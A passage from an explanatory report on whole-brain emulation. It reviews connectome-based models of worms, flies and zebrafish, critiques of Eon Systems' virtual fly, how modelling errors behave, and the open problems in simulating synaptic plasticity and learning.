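One of those models predicted each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past activity. Models that could combine information across neurons showed no clear advantage. This is a poor sign for emulation, which has to reproduce how neurons affect one another. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps fish learn and remember. Nobody knows how much better a model could do, because some of the brain's activity is random and some depends on things the team did not record.

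Adding the wiring might improve the forecasts, and the team chose this fish partly so that someone could try. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that wrote new forecasting programs for the benchmark. Without the real wiring map, one of these programs learned a substitute from the recorded activity. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026), a conference abstract, reports matching activity to wiring for most of the fish's neurons. The researchers are using the matched data to study particular circuits, such as those that control movement.

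No published test seems to show yet whether the wiring improves the forecasts. An answer may take a while, because the embargo on outside papers runs until December 2027. It would be useful because this is the first vertebrate in which anyone can compare forecasts with and without a whole-brain map. Even a good result could not show that a model predicts individual spikes correctly, because the recording has only about one frame per second.

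### Inferring function from dead tissue

Researchers can cut preserved tissue into pieces and image them all in parallel, for as long as they like. If they could work out from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves, they would need far fewer recordings of living brains.

The best evidence that this is possible concerns synapses. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes a 2021 experiment in which Holler and colleagues inserted tiny electrodes into pairs of neighbouring neurons in thin slices of mouse cortex. They triggered one neuron and measured the response in the other, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the two. Larger synapses produced stronger signals.

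*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* cites several studies in which a synapse's strength correlated well with the size of its spine, the small bump on the receiving neuron where the synapse sits. Spines also grow when synapses strengthen. An electron microscope can measure both synapses and spines, so a connectome could include a rough estimate of each connection's strength.

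Anatomy gives a rough estimate of a synapse's strength, but how rough is still unclear. Kording and colleagues say that size and cell type explain a substantial part of the variation in strength for some kinds of synapse, but that synapses that look alike can behave differently. Holler's team also found that a single synapse can release several packets of transmitter at once, which lets its strength vary more than neuroscientists had thought. We can also learn little from a synapse's size about how easily the receiving neuron fires.

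Kording and colleagues propose to infer the rest with a machine-learning model. Researchers would measure how a piece of living tissue responds to drugs or stimulation, then preserve it and image its structure and proteins. The model would learn to predict the measurements from the images and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. Training it would require examples of each kind of component, but no recording of the whole circuit. The trained model could in principle be applied to a brain that nobody had recorded.

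The training data do not exist yet. Kording and colleagues think the model would probably need examples from hundreds of types of synapse and cell, each under several conditions. They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers know the cell types well and can control exactly what light enters, and they say the program fails if the method fails there.

They also list many ways it could go wrong. Some of what determines a neuron's behaviour may disappear after death, or current labels may not detect it. Nobody knows whether small errors in billions of synapses would cancel out or add up. A model trained on mice might not work on people. The last problem seems especially serious for a human emulation, because living human brain tissue is much harder to get than mouse tissue.

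Another approach is to use the real wiring and adjust the missing values until the model can perform a task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for a fly's vision in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, and their models predicted real neural activity. But success at the task did not determine how the circuit worked. Liu notes that two groups of these models had almost the same error, 5.297 and 5.316, but one type of motion-detecting neuron responded most strongly to opposite directions in the two groups. *FlyHack* (2026) likewise found that explanations of the model's behaviour depended on which trained version the researchers examined. The approach would be even harder to use on a whole person, because no single task covers everything a researcher's brain does.

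Schons calls inference from structure speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammal emulation would need. A sensible project would run those studies before starting a $100 billion human map, because their results would determine what the map has to include.

### Membrane proteins and glia

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple (known online as davidad) argues that a map of shapes and connections would leave out something essential. Dalrymple reasons that because people can react in a fraction of a second, individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only about the width of the gap at a synapse, so everything else that happens so quickly must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in the brain exist only across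 membranes. Fast thinking must therefore depend on what happens at membranes and synapses, and an emulation could ignore most of the other machinery inside cells.

But membranes differ in their proteins, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones and help to start and end spikes. Dalrymple expects at least dozens of these proteins to differ in ways that matter, so researchers would have to measure the density of each one throughout the brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that there may be only a few hundred types of neuron and that a cell's shape may be enough to identify its type, which would make the task much easier. Dalrymple doubts this, because much of a person's memory may be stored in the density of receptors at individual synapses.

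Dalrymple estimates about a 70 percent chance that membrane proteins will be an obstacle, and about a 30 percent chance that glia, the brain's other main group of cells, will be. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that glia can alter both the signals at synapses and the speed at which neurons conduct them, so the argument from speed may not rule glia out. Dalrymple agrees that glia might matter, but says they probably also work through membrane proteins and would be included in a brain scan anyway. Sandberg thinks glia may do a fair amount of computing, but slowly, so emulating them might take a lot of memory and less processing power. He sees the small number of people studying glia as a bigger problem.

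The argument from speed is convincing for quick reactions, but research takes hours or days, which gives slower processes time to have an effect. Slow chemistry can also affect fast thinking by setting how strongly neurons respond. A frozen emulation could hold those settings constant, but its builders would still need to know what they were.

The obvious way to measure the proteins is to stain expanded tissue in repeated rounds, but nobody knows how many rounds the tissue would survive. Dalrymple suggests instead labeling the proteins in samples from every brain region and learning to predict their densities from the shapes of cells and synapses. If that worked, the full scan could use a faster method that records only shapes.

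Dalrymple would test the whole process on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They can be thin enough for a microscope to film every cell, so researchers could record one, preserve and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. This would also provide some human data, which mouse experiments cannot. But an organoid does not perform any particular task, so the test could not show whether a model had kept a memory or a skill.

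## What have models of worms, flies and fish achieved?

Models built from real wiring can predict which of a fly's neurons take part in simple behaviours such as feeding, and they can produce a few reflexes in a simulated body. No model of a worm, fly or fish reproduces everything the animal does. In the most lifelike demonstrations, ready-made software moves the legs, and the modelled brain only sends that software simple commands.

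### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. An ordinary computer can run a model of that size, but modellers know too little about what the connections do.

To measure how a worm neuron responds electrically, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to one cell at a time. They have done this for only a small part of the nervous system, so Zanichelli and colleagues count the strength and timing of most synapses as missing data. Most worm neurons also seem to pass on signals that rise and fall smoothly instead of firing spikes, so a model has to get the size of each signal right as well as its timing.

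Modellers could estimate some of these values from recordings, but the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons. Combining data from several worms also introduces errors, because up to 40 or 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Worm neurons also communicate by releasing more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can reach cells not connected to the neuron by a synapse. Biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs, but no worm simulation includes them.

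In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the flow of signals. They used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and filmed how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested, because neurons also signal outside the synapses. Many of the fast responses depended on the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides, so a model cannot treat these chemicals as a slow background influence.

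Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, wants to supplement the worm's map with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

Progress on emulating the worm has been discouraging, but this partly reflects low investment. Zanichelli and colleagues say the data come from many uncoordinated laboratories, none of which has all the skills needed. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every worm neuron responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. That would be a small project for a government-funded programme, and it would show whether complete data are enough to emulate even this animal.

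### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from the bottom up. It combined a map of the worm's wiring with a simulated body and models of ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that carry its electrical signals. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's channels, so the project inferred others from similar channels in other species.

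The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body encounters can affect the neurons. The model does not follow chemical trails, move toward a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, added the missing feedback. It models 136 of the neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and including 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these against electrode recordings and assigned values to the other neurons according to their function.

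Next they adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of model neurons was about as correlated as that of the same pairs in recordings. The correlations had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated worm wriggles towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed its synapses or gap junctions, it no longer moved forward properly.

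That shows that the model needs connections, but not that the worm's real wiring determines its activity. The team fitted the synapses to the recordings without strictly constraining them to match the known neurotransmitters, so a connection that is inhibitory in the worm could be excitatory in the model. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the nervous system.

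### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models of the fly brain have had clearer successes. One reason is that biologists can switch individual types of fly neuron on or off, so they can check a model's predictions one by one.

Shiu and colleagues published the best-known whole-brain model in 2024. It is based on the map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and includes the 127,400 that people had proofread and their 50 million synapses. The model represents every neuron as a point neuron with the same settings. Each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether its synapses excite or inhibit.

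Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reused the model and give its equations:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is a neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When a neuron fires, each of its excitatory synapses raises g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts, and each inhibitory synapse lowers it by the same amount. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage passes −45 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at almost the same moment.

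The 0.275 is the only number Shiu's team tuned. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The researchers then stimulated neurons in the model that sense sugar, water, bitter tastes and touch on the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded. They also silenced neurons in the model to see which ones were needed for a behaviour. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91 percent of 164 predictions. One successful prediction, that a little-studied group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, was new to biologists.

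This is strong evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, but the test was fairly easy. It focused mainly on feeding and antennal grooming, two circuits that biologists already understood well, and the team had tuned the model on feeding. Most of the predictions were about whether a neuron responds or whether a behaviour depends on it, which is much easier than predicting when the neuron will spike. *Connectomes* argues that models with such simple neurons can make predictions only about populations, not single cells. The model also has fixed synapses, no gap junctions and no activity until it is stimulated.

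### Training a model of the fly's vision

Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of fly vision with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and trained it on a task to find the missing values. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same small circuit across hundreds of columns. In the model, all neurons of one type share the same values, so there were far fewer to find than if every neuron had its own.

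The team showed the model film clips and adjusted those settings until it could compute the direction of motion in each part of the scene. Although they did not train it on recordings of neurons, its cells developed known properties of the real ones. For example, in the model, the cell types that detect motion in real flies came to respond most strongly to motion in particular directions. Performance depended strongly on having the right connections and the right signs.

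The method worked because biologists knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, says the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do. The emulation also covers only one region, and it is generic because the team repeated a template rather than copying every cell of a particular fly.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom its antennae, and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team had connected published models of the fly's brain, vision and body.

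The system runs in a loop. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses. Eon says the 15-millisecond interval may be too slow for some behaviours.

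Most of the outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Flies have more than 1,000 of them, but Eon's team picked only two types for steering, one for forward speed and a few for grooming. Activity in MN9 triggers feeding.

Controllers in the simulated body, NeuroMechFly, coordinate the legs in Eon's simulation, rather than the brain model. Researchers had already trained these controllers to imitate the walking of real flies. In a real fly, the nerve cord coordinates the legs, but Eon's model leaves it out. Zanichelli and colleagues cite about 15,000 neurons for one map of the cord and about 33,000 for another. The omission is serious because The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that a circuit in the cord lets even headless flies walk.

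Eon Systems acknowledges most of these limits. The company calls the activity in its visual model somewhat "decorative", because it barely affects what the simulated fly does, and says it chose some of the links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce the animal's whole range of behaviour.

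Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking routines can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour, which hides mistakes in the brain model. The virtual world was also so simple that the simulated fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

A simple script could have produced much the same video with only three rules: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. The same controllers would then make the same movements. The video therefore cannot show whether the brain model did anything the script could not.

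Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point with a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained another network to translate between them, and the simulated fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that a random network might also produce a walking fly if someone attached it to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did.

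The Transmitter says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the walking skill came from outside the connectome. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, agreed that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it an embodied model.

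The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released its code for joining brain and body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years. Nobody has mapped those neurons. Mapping them would take about five years under Schons's optimistic plan, and 10 to 15 years according to the McGovern Institute's article. Eon would therefore have to guess most of the wiring in a mouse model it finished by 2028.

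### What the fly's wiring can do by itself

More demonstrations followed the release of the male fly map in September 2026, including a virtual fly that played the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned only one song and made little use of what it saw.

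Two studies from late 2026 are more informative because they left the network untrained and compared real wiring with shuffled wiring. Both used maps that include the nerve cord.

Minnick and colleagues kept all of Shiu's settings and stimulated 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew. Seven passed, meaning that they carried the signal, stopped carrying it when the team shuffled the wiring, and met criteria the team had written down beforehand. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input.

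Two of the seven passes were doubtful. Both were steering pathways that met the criteria by sending more activity to the legs on one side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. The escape pathway failed at its last step because real flies rely there on gap junctions that the map does not show. It worked once the team added a connection by hand.

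The team then put the network in NeuroMechFly's body, where it reached 95 percent of the odour sources in obstacle courses. With shuffled wiring, it reached only 18 percent. This looked like good evidence that the real wiring could guide a fly to food.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system to find out where the navigation came from. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's two sides and turned the body. The network gave that rule one number, the valence, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided the odour. Muñoz Arias removed the rule, then restored it and held the valence constant.

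| Set-up | Sources reached out of 32, Minnick and colleagues | Sources reached out of 32, Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Odour-learning region removed | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, turning rule off | Not tested | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, number fixed | Not tested | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, number fixed | Not tested | 22.9 |
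| Odour-learning region removed, number fixed | Not tested | 24.8 |

Without the rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed, damaged and shuffled brains navigated about as well as an intact one. The rebuild never matched the original score, and Muñoz Arias had to fill some gaps in the published description, but the pattern is clear. Minnick and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that the real wiring produces a strong approach signal when the fly smells something, but they say their tests do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

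Muñoz Arias also ran a female and a male connectome in simulated bodies to see what they could do without such help. Sugar made both flies extend their feeding tubes. When the simulation pushed a leg joint, the leg muscles resisted. Muñoz Arias changed the simulated muscles in 40 tests, sometimes replacing them with electric motors, and the reflex persisted in 39. In the male, an expanding dark disc activated the neurons that trigger escape.

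Neither fly could stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. The leg circuits almost never produced a stepping rhythm with spiking neurons, but they did when Muñoz Arias used units that represent only an average firing rate. The wiring seems to contain local reflexes and commands, while coordination depends on something these models get wrong or omit.

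### Fish models

Fish models are at an earlier stage because there was no whole-brain map until the draft of 2026. The best test that combines wiring with activity covers only about 2 percent of the brain. For that test, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of a larval zebrafish's brainstem that helps hold its eyes in position. They turned the map into a very simple model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs.

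The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish, so one fish's wiring reflected features common to the species. Holding the eyes still is a simple task, though, and a model this simple could not reproduce circuits whose responses change sharply at a threshold.

simZFish, also from 2024, covers a whole behaviour but uses recordings instead of a connectome. Its builders recorded 3,070 neurons from 12 fish that were watching moving patterns, sorted them into types and built a small network from those types. In a simulated body, and later in a swimming robot, the network held its position in flowing water by sight alone. It is a useful model of one reflex, but each of its units stands for a whole population of neurons.

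### Do larger brains tolerate cruder neurons?

The neurons in Shiu's fly model are far simpler than those in BAAIWorm, yet the fly model has made better-tested predictions. This may be because the worm has only 302 neurons and many of them have distinct functions, so modelling one incorrectly can ruin a behaviour. In larger brains, many similar cells contribute to each function, so errors in individual cells may cancel out, which would be good news for human emulation. Artificial neural networks give some support to this idea, because they often keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their values.

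Errors tend to cancel when they are random, but not when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs, and a model gets each one wrong by about 30 percent in a random direction. The total will typically be wrong by 30 ÷ √1,000, or about 1 percent. If the model instead makes every input 30 percent too strong, the total is 30 percent too high, however many inputs there are.

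Systematic errors matter even more where excitation and inhibition nearly balance. A neuron that receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition has a net input of 10. Overestimating the excitation by 10 percent doubles the net input to 20.

The fly studies provide some evidence that models can tolerate missing neurons and altered connections. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20 percent of neurons, the fly still reached 2.5 of 3 odour sources on average, but removing the 1 percent with the most synapses stopped it completely. Navigation in that system depended on a single number, so the test is weak evidence of how well a more complicated skill would survive. Muñoz Arias found that feeding still worked after shuffling connections among neurons of the same type, but almost disappeared after shuffling the synapse counts. The leg reflex usually also depended on exactly which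 neurons were connected.

The fly model that Minnick and colleagues built also made a clear systematic error. In real flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that flies use to learn about smells. In the model, any odour activated about 68 percent of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same for two different odours. The main cause was one class of neurons. In real flies, these neurons excite their neighbours largely through gap junctions, but the model treated their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation, which started activity that never died down.

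Cutting the strength of those synapses to 15 percent brought the response close to that of a real fly. The team knew what to aim for because other researchers had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies. People building a human emulation would have no such recordings for most of the brain.

Drugs cause systematic changes of this kind in people. About 100 micrograms of LSD can transform someone's thinking for hours by acting on certain receptors, while leaving nearly all the wiring as it was. LSD also changes the behaviour of small groups of neurons, so researchers could catch a comparable modelling error in a small piece of tissue, provided the error shows up in isolated tissue and they test the right type of cell under the right conditions.

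Random mistakes, such as occasional missed synapses, therefore look much less worrying than a wrong assumption about a whole class of cells. A larger brain makes random mistakes matter less, but it doesn't help with a wrong assumption of this kind. This matters particularly for crude emulations, because simplifying every neuron in the same way is likely to produce errors in the same direction.

Researchers could get better evidence by running the same simple neuron model on the worm, the fly and the fish, then measuring how well it predicts the effects of stimulating single neurons. If larger brains tolerate simplification better, removing detail should reduce accuracy less in them. The worm would be an awkward comparison because so few of its neurons spike. Researchers could also check whether a model's errors tend to go in the same direction for all neurons of one type, in which case they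 would not cancel out.

The tests should include behaviours not used to tune the model, and should compare the model with a version whose wiring has been shuffled and with a simple script. Carboncopies Foundation would also check the model's internal workings, such as whether a fly's internal compass works as it does in the animal and what the neurons do when the fly is not performing a task. Worms, flies and fish have no neocortex, the layered sheet of tissue that people use for reasoning, so even a good result would need repeating in a mouse before anyone relied on it for a human.

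## Could a crude emulation learn and remember?

An emulation with fixed synapses would probably lose each new thought within seconds or minutes. Research builds on results from earlier days and weeks, so an emulated researcher would almost certainly need synapses that change. Neuroscientists do not yet know the rules for those changes well enough to put them into a model of a human brain. Measuring them might cost from $100 million to $10 billion or more, depending mainly on how many measurements it takes.

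Fixed synapses matter little in a test of whether sugar makes an emulated fly extend its feeding tube. But an emulated researcher who learns on Monday why an approach fails has to remember it on Tuesday.

### Four timescales of change

| Process | Timescale | Main use | Where models include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Milliseconds | Perceiving, reacting, holding a thought | All spiking models |
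| Short-term synaptic change | Up to seconds | Adjusting to recent activity | Some large models |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | Minutes to hours, sometimes longer | Learning | Mostly single synapses and small or invented networks |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Lasting memory, recovery from injury | Mostly simplified networks |

Firing is the best understood of the four. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in 1952, and modellers still use them.

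There are also good models of short-term change in synapses. When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, some of its synapses briefly weaken and others briefly strengthen. In one standard model, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, each synapse has a pool of resources that each spike depletes and that recovers over time. If each spike used 40 percent of what was left, the fourth spike in a rapid burst would have about a fifth of the first one's effect (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Zanichelli and colleagues include short-term change in the more detailed of their two scenarios for running a human brain, but neither scenario includes longer-lasting change.

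Long-term change in synapses seems to happen in two phases. *Plastic Arbor* (Luboeinski, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a model in which an early change to a synapse fades over about two hours. The change lasts only if it was large enough to leave a chemical tag on the synapse, and if the neuron then makes new proteins that the tagged synapse captures. The team ran networks of such neurons for several simulated hours, so software can already handle rules of this kind, but it is hard to know whether the rules are right.

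The growth and loss of synapses is the least predictable process. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many factors that affect it. For example, larger synapses tend to last longer, and blocking a network's activity for more than eight hours can make neurons grow new connections. But nobody can predict exactly where or when a synapse will appear or vanish, so modellers treat these events as partly random. Some of the randomness may be real, because turnover continues even when researchers block neural activity.

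Researchers can follow this turnover in living animals with microscopes, but only in small parts of a network. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. Fear training reorganised the synapses on the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive most inputs, but stabilised those near the start of the axon, a difference that a single rule for all inhibitory synapses would have missed.

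Synapse turnover also raises the question of how memories last. Fauth and colleagues discuss models in which a memory depends on strong connections within a group of neurons, so it can survive while individual synapses come and go. If memories work this way, a crude emulation could retain a memory even if the scan missed some of its synapses. But an emulation that learns would have to replace synapses lost to turnover in suitable places, or it would gradually erase the memories the scan had captured.

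Its builders could avoid that danger by letting synapses change strength but not appear or vanish. This might reduce how much the emulation could remember. In one model that Fauth and colleagues cite, rewiring substantially increased the number of patterns a sparsely connected network could store.

### A standard learning rule

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, is one of the most widely used rules for long-term change. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and weakens if it fires just after. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. One pair of spikes then changes the synapse's strength, w, by:

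Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ), when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ × e^(−|Δt|/τ), when Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly it shrinks as the spikes move further apart in time. To reproduce the classic STDP curve, Luboeinski and colleagues use 0.01 for A₊, 0.0105 for A₋ and 20 milliseconds for τ, with a starting strength of 1.

If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse's strength rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.006. After 60 such pairs, one per second for a minute, its strength has risen from 1 to about 1.36. If the receiving neuron fires first, the same number of pairs lowers it from 1 to about 0.62. If the sending neuron fires first but the gap is 50 milliseconds, 60 pairs raise it only to 1.05.

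This rule is easy to add to an emulation because it needs only spike times. The emulation would certainly change with experience, but it might not learn what a person would learn.

### Why rules from a dish may fail in a brain

Much of the evidence for STDP comes from slices of brain tissue and cultured neurons, often from young rodents. The fluid in those experiments usually contains 2 to 3 millimoles of calcium per litre, whereas a young rodent's brain has about 1.3 to 1.8. The difference matters because the amount of calcium entering the receiving neuron helps determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens.

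Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, describe an experiment that paired single spikes in slices of hippocampus at three calcium levels:

| Calcium (millimoles per litre) | Sending neuron fires first | Receiving neuron fires first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Synapse strengthens | Synapse weakens |
| 1.8 | Synapse weakens | Synapse weakens |
| 1.3 | No change | No change |

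At the calcium levels found in the brain, the textbook rule disappeared. The experimenters could restore it by pairing spikes 5 to 10 times per second instead of 0.3, or by making the receiving neuron fire three or four times instead of once. A computer model of the cortex behaved similarly. According to *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, lowering calcium to 1.2 millimoles per litre made synapses change less, and they then strengthened only when the neurons fired at least 30 times per second.

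Dopamine and similar chemicals can also change the rule. Inglebert and Debanne cite work in which activating one type of dopamine receptor made hippocampal synapses strengthen when they would otherwise have weakened. An emulation that tracked only spikes could therefore change a synapse in the wrong direction.

Some learning in living animals looks unlike STDP. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a hippocampal rule in which a single long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites strengthens inputs that were active within seconds of it, whether before or after. The STDP formula, by contrast, gives practically no change for two spikes a second apart.

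In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama studied synapses in living animals as they learned and found that parts of the same neuron can follow different rules. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, Komiyama describes a neuron's compartments as performing distinct computations in parallel. A point neuron has no compartments, so it would need an extra label on each synapse to apply the right rule. Besides changing synapses, learning changes the shape of dendrites and how easily they respond, according to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*.

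Some evidence is encouraging. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* describes a model neuron whose plasticity held up under the irregular activity found in living brains. Modellers have also moved beyond rules based on spike timing alone, partly because experiments showed that the rate and number of stimuli matter too, as *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* explains. Rules based on calcium can account for both timing and rate.

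But these newer rules still rely on rough corrections. For their network simulations, Luboeinski and colleagues took calcium values fitted to data from brain slices and multiplied them by 0.6 to represent a living brain. One correction factor is unlikely to suit every type of synapse in the human brain.

An emulation with inaccurate learning rules could be less stable than one whose synapses never change. When a synapse strengthens, the receiving neuron becomes more likely to fire along with the sender, which can strengthen the synapse further. Real brains have slower processes that push activity back towards a normal level. If these processes were poorly balanced against learning in an emulation, its activity might run out of control after hours of apparently normal behaviour.

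Good rules could instead correct some of the builders' other mistakes. Luboeinski and colleagues simulated a neuron whose adjustable synapse kept it firing about 50 times per second under most changes in its other input. In the same way, an emulation might compensate for neurons whose thresholds were slightly wrong. A frozen emulation couldn't do this, so its builders would have to get more of the values right from the start.

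### What a frozen emulation could do

A frozen emulation with good enough wiring and neuron settings might recall a theorem, answer a short question or notice a mistake in a paragraph. Even this assumes that the model can recover memories from a wiring map. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) advertises a challenge to decode just one non-trivial memory from such a map.

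A frozen emulation could hold a new idea only as continuing activity, much as people remember a phone number by repeating it. It would lose the idea once its attention moved elsewhere. Nobody has run a frozen emulation of any mammal, so the estimate that one would behave plausibly for "seconds or minutes" is an informed guess.

Dalrymple draws a useful comparison with patient H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of H.M.'s hippocampus on both sides to treat epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation and keep a number in mind by concentrating on it, but he soon forgot new events.

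H.M. could still learn some skills, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days although he did not remember having practised. Synapses elsewhere in his brain were still changing. A frozen emulation's synapses would not change, so it could not learn even a simple skill like this.

This would also make it harder to give the emulation a body. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the view that an emulated person could manage with a generic virtual body if the brain could adapt to it. A frozen brain could not adapt, so its builders would have to match the original body's signals much more closely, or find a way for it to communicate without a body.

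### Could notes replace memory?

People with severe amnesia often rely on written notes, and a frozen emulation could try using them too. Suppose it could work coherently for ten minutes at a time and spent half of each session reading. At 250 words per minute, it could read about 1,250 words of notes. It would probably retain less than that, because people remember the beginning of a text partly by forming new memories as they read, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

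Notes would preserve facts and decisions, such as why an earlier approach failed. They would be much worse at preserving what researchers learn through practice, such as fluency in a new branch of mathematics or a sense of which ideas are promising. An unfamiliar concept would seem new to the emulation each time it came up.

Language models can do long tasks while their internal weights stay fixed because their developers train them to use many thousands of words of text at once. People can keep only a few items in mind, so a human emulation with fixed synapses could not use the same text as well if it were given as notes.

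The most promising use of such emulations would be to split a project into tasks that take a few minutes each. Operators could start many copies from the same saved state and ask each to check one step of a proof or give a first reaction to a proposed experiment. Living researchers would have to choose the questions and combine the answers. This could help, but it would fall far short of a team of emulated researchers pursuing their own ideas.

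### Measuring the update rules

To build a learning emulation, researchers would need to know how each type of neuron changes when it receives particular inputs in a particular state. They could collect this information in four steps:

1. Turn human stem cells into neurons in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, and wait one to three months for them to mature.
2. Stimulate the neurons with light or electricity, while controlling the chemicals around them.
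3. Fix the cells at a chosen time, from minutes to days later.
4. Stain them and use a microscope to see which molecules have changed.

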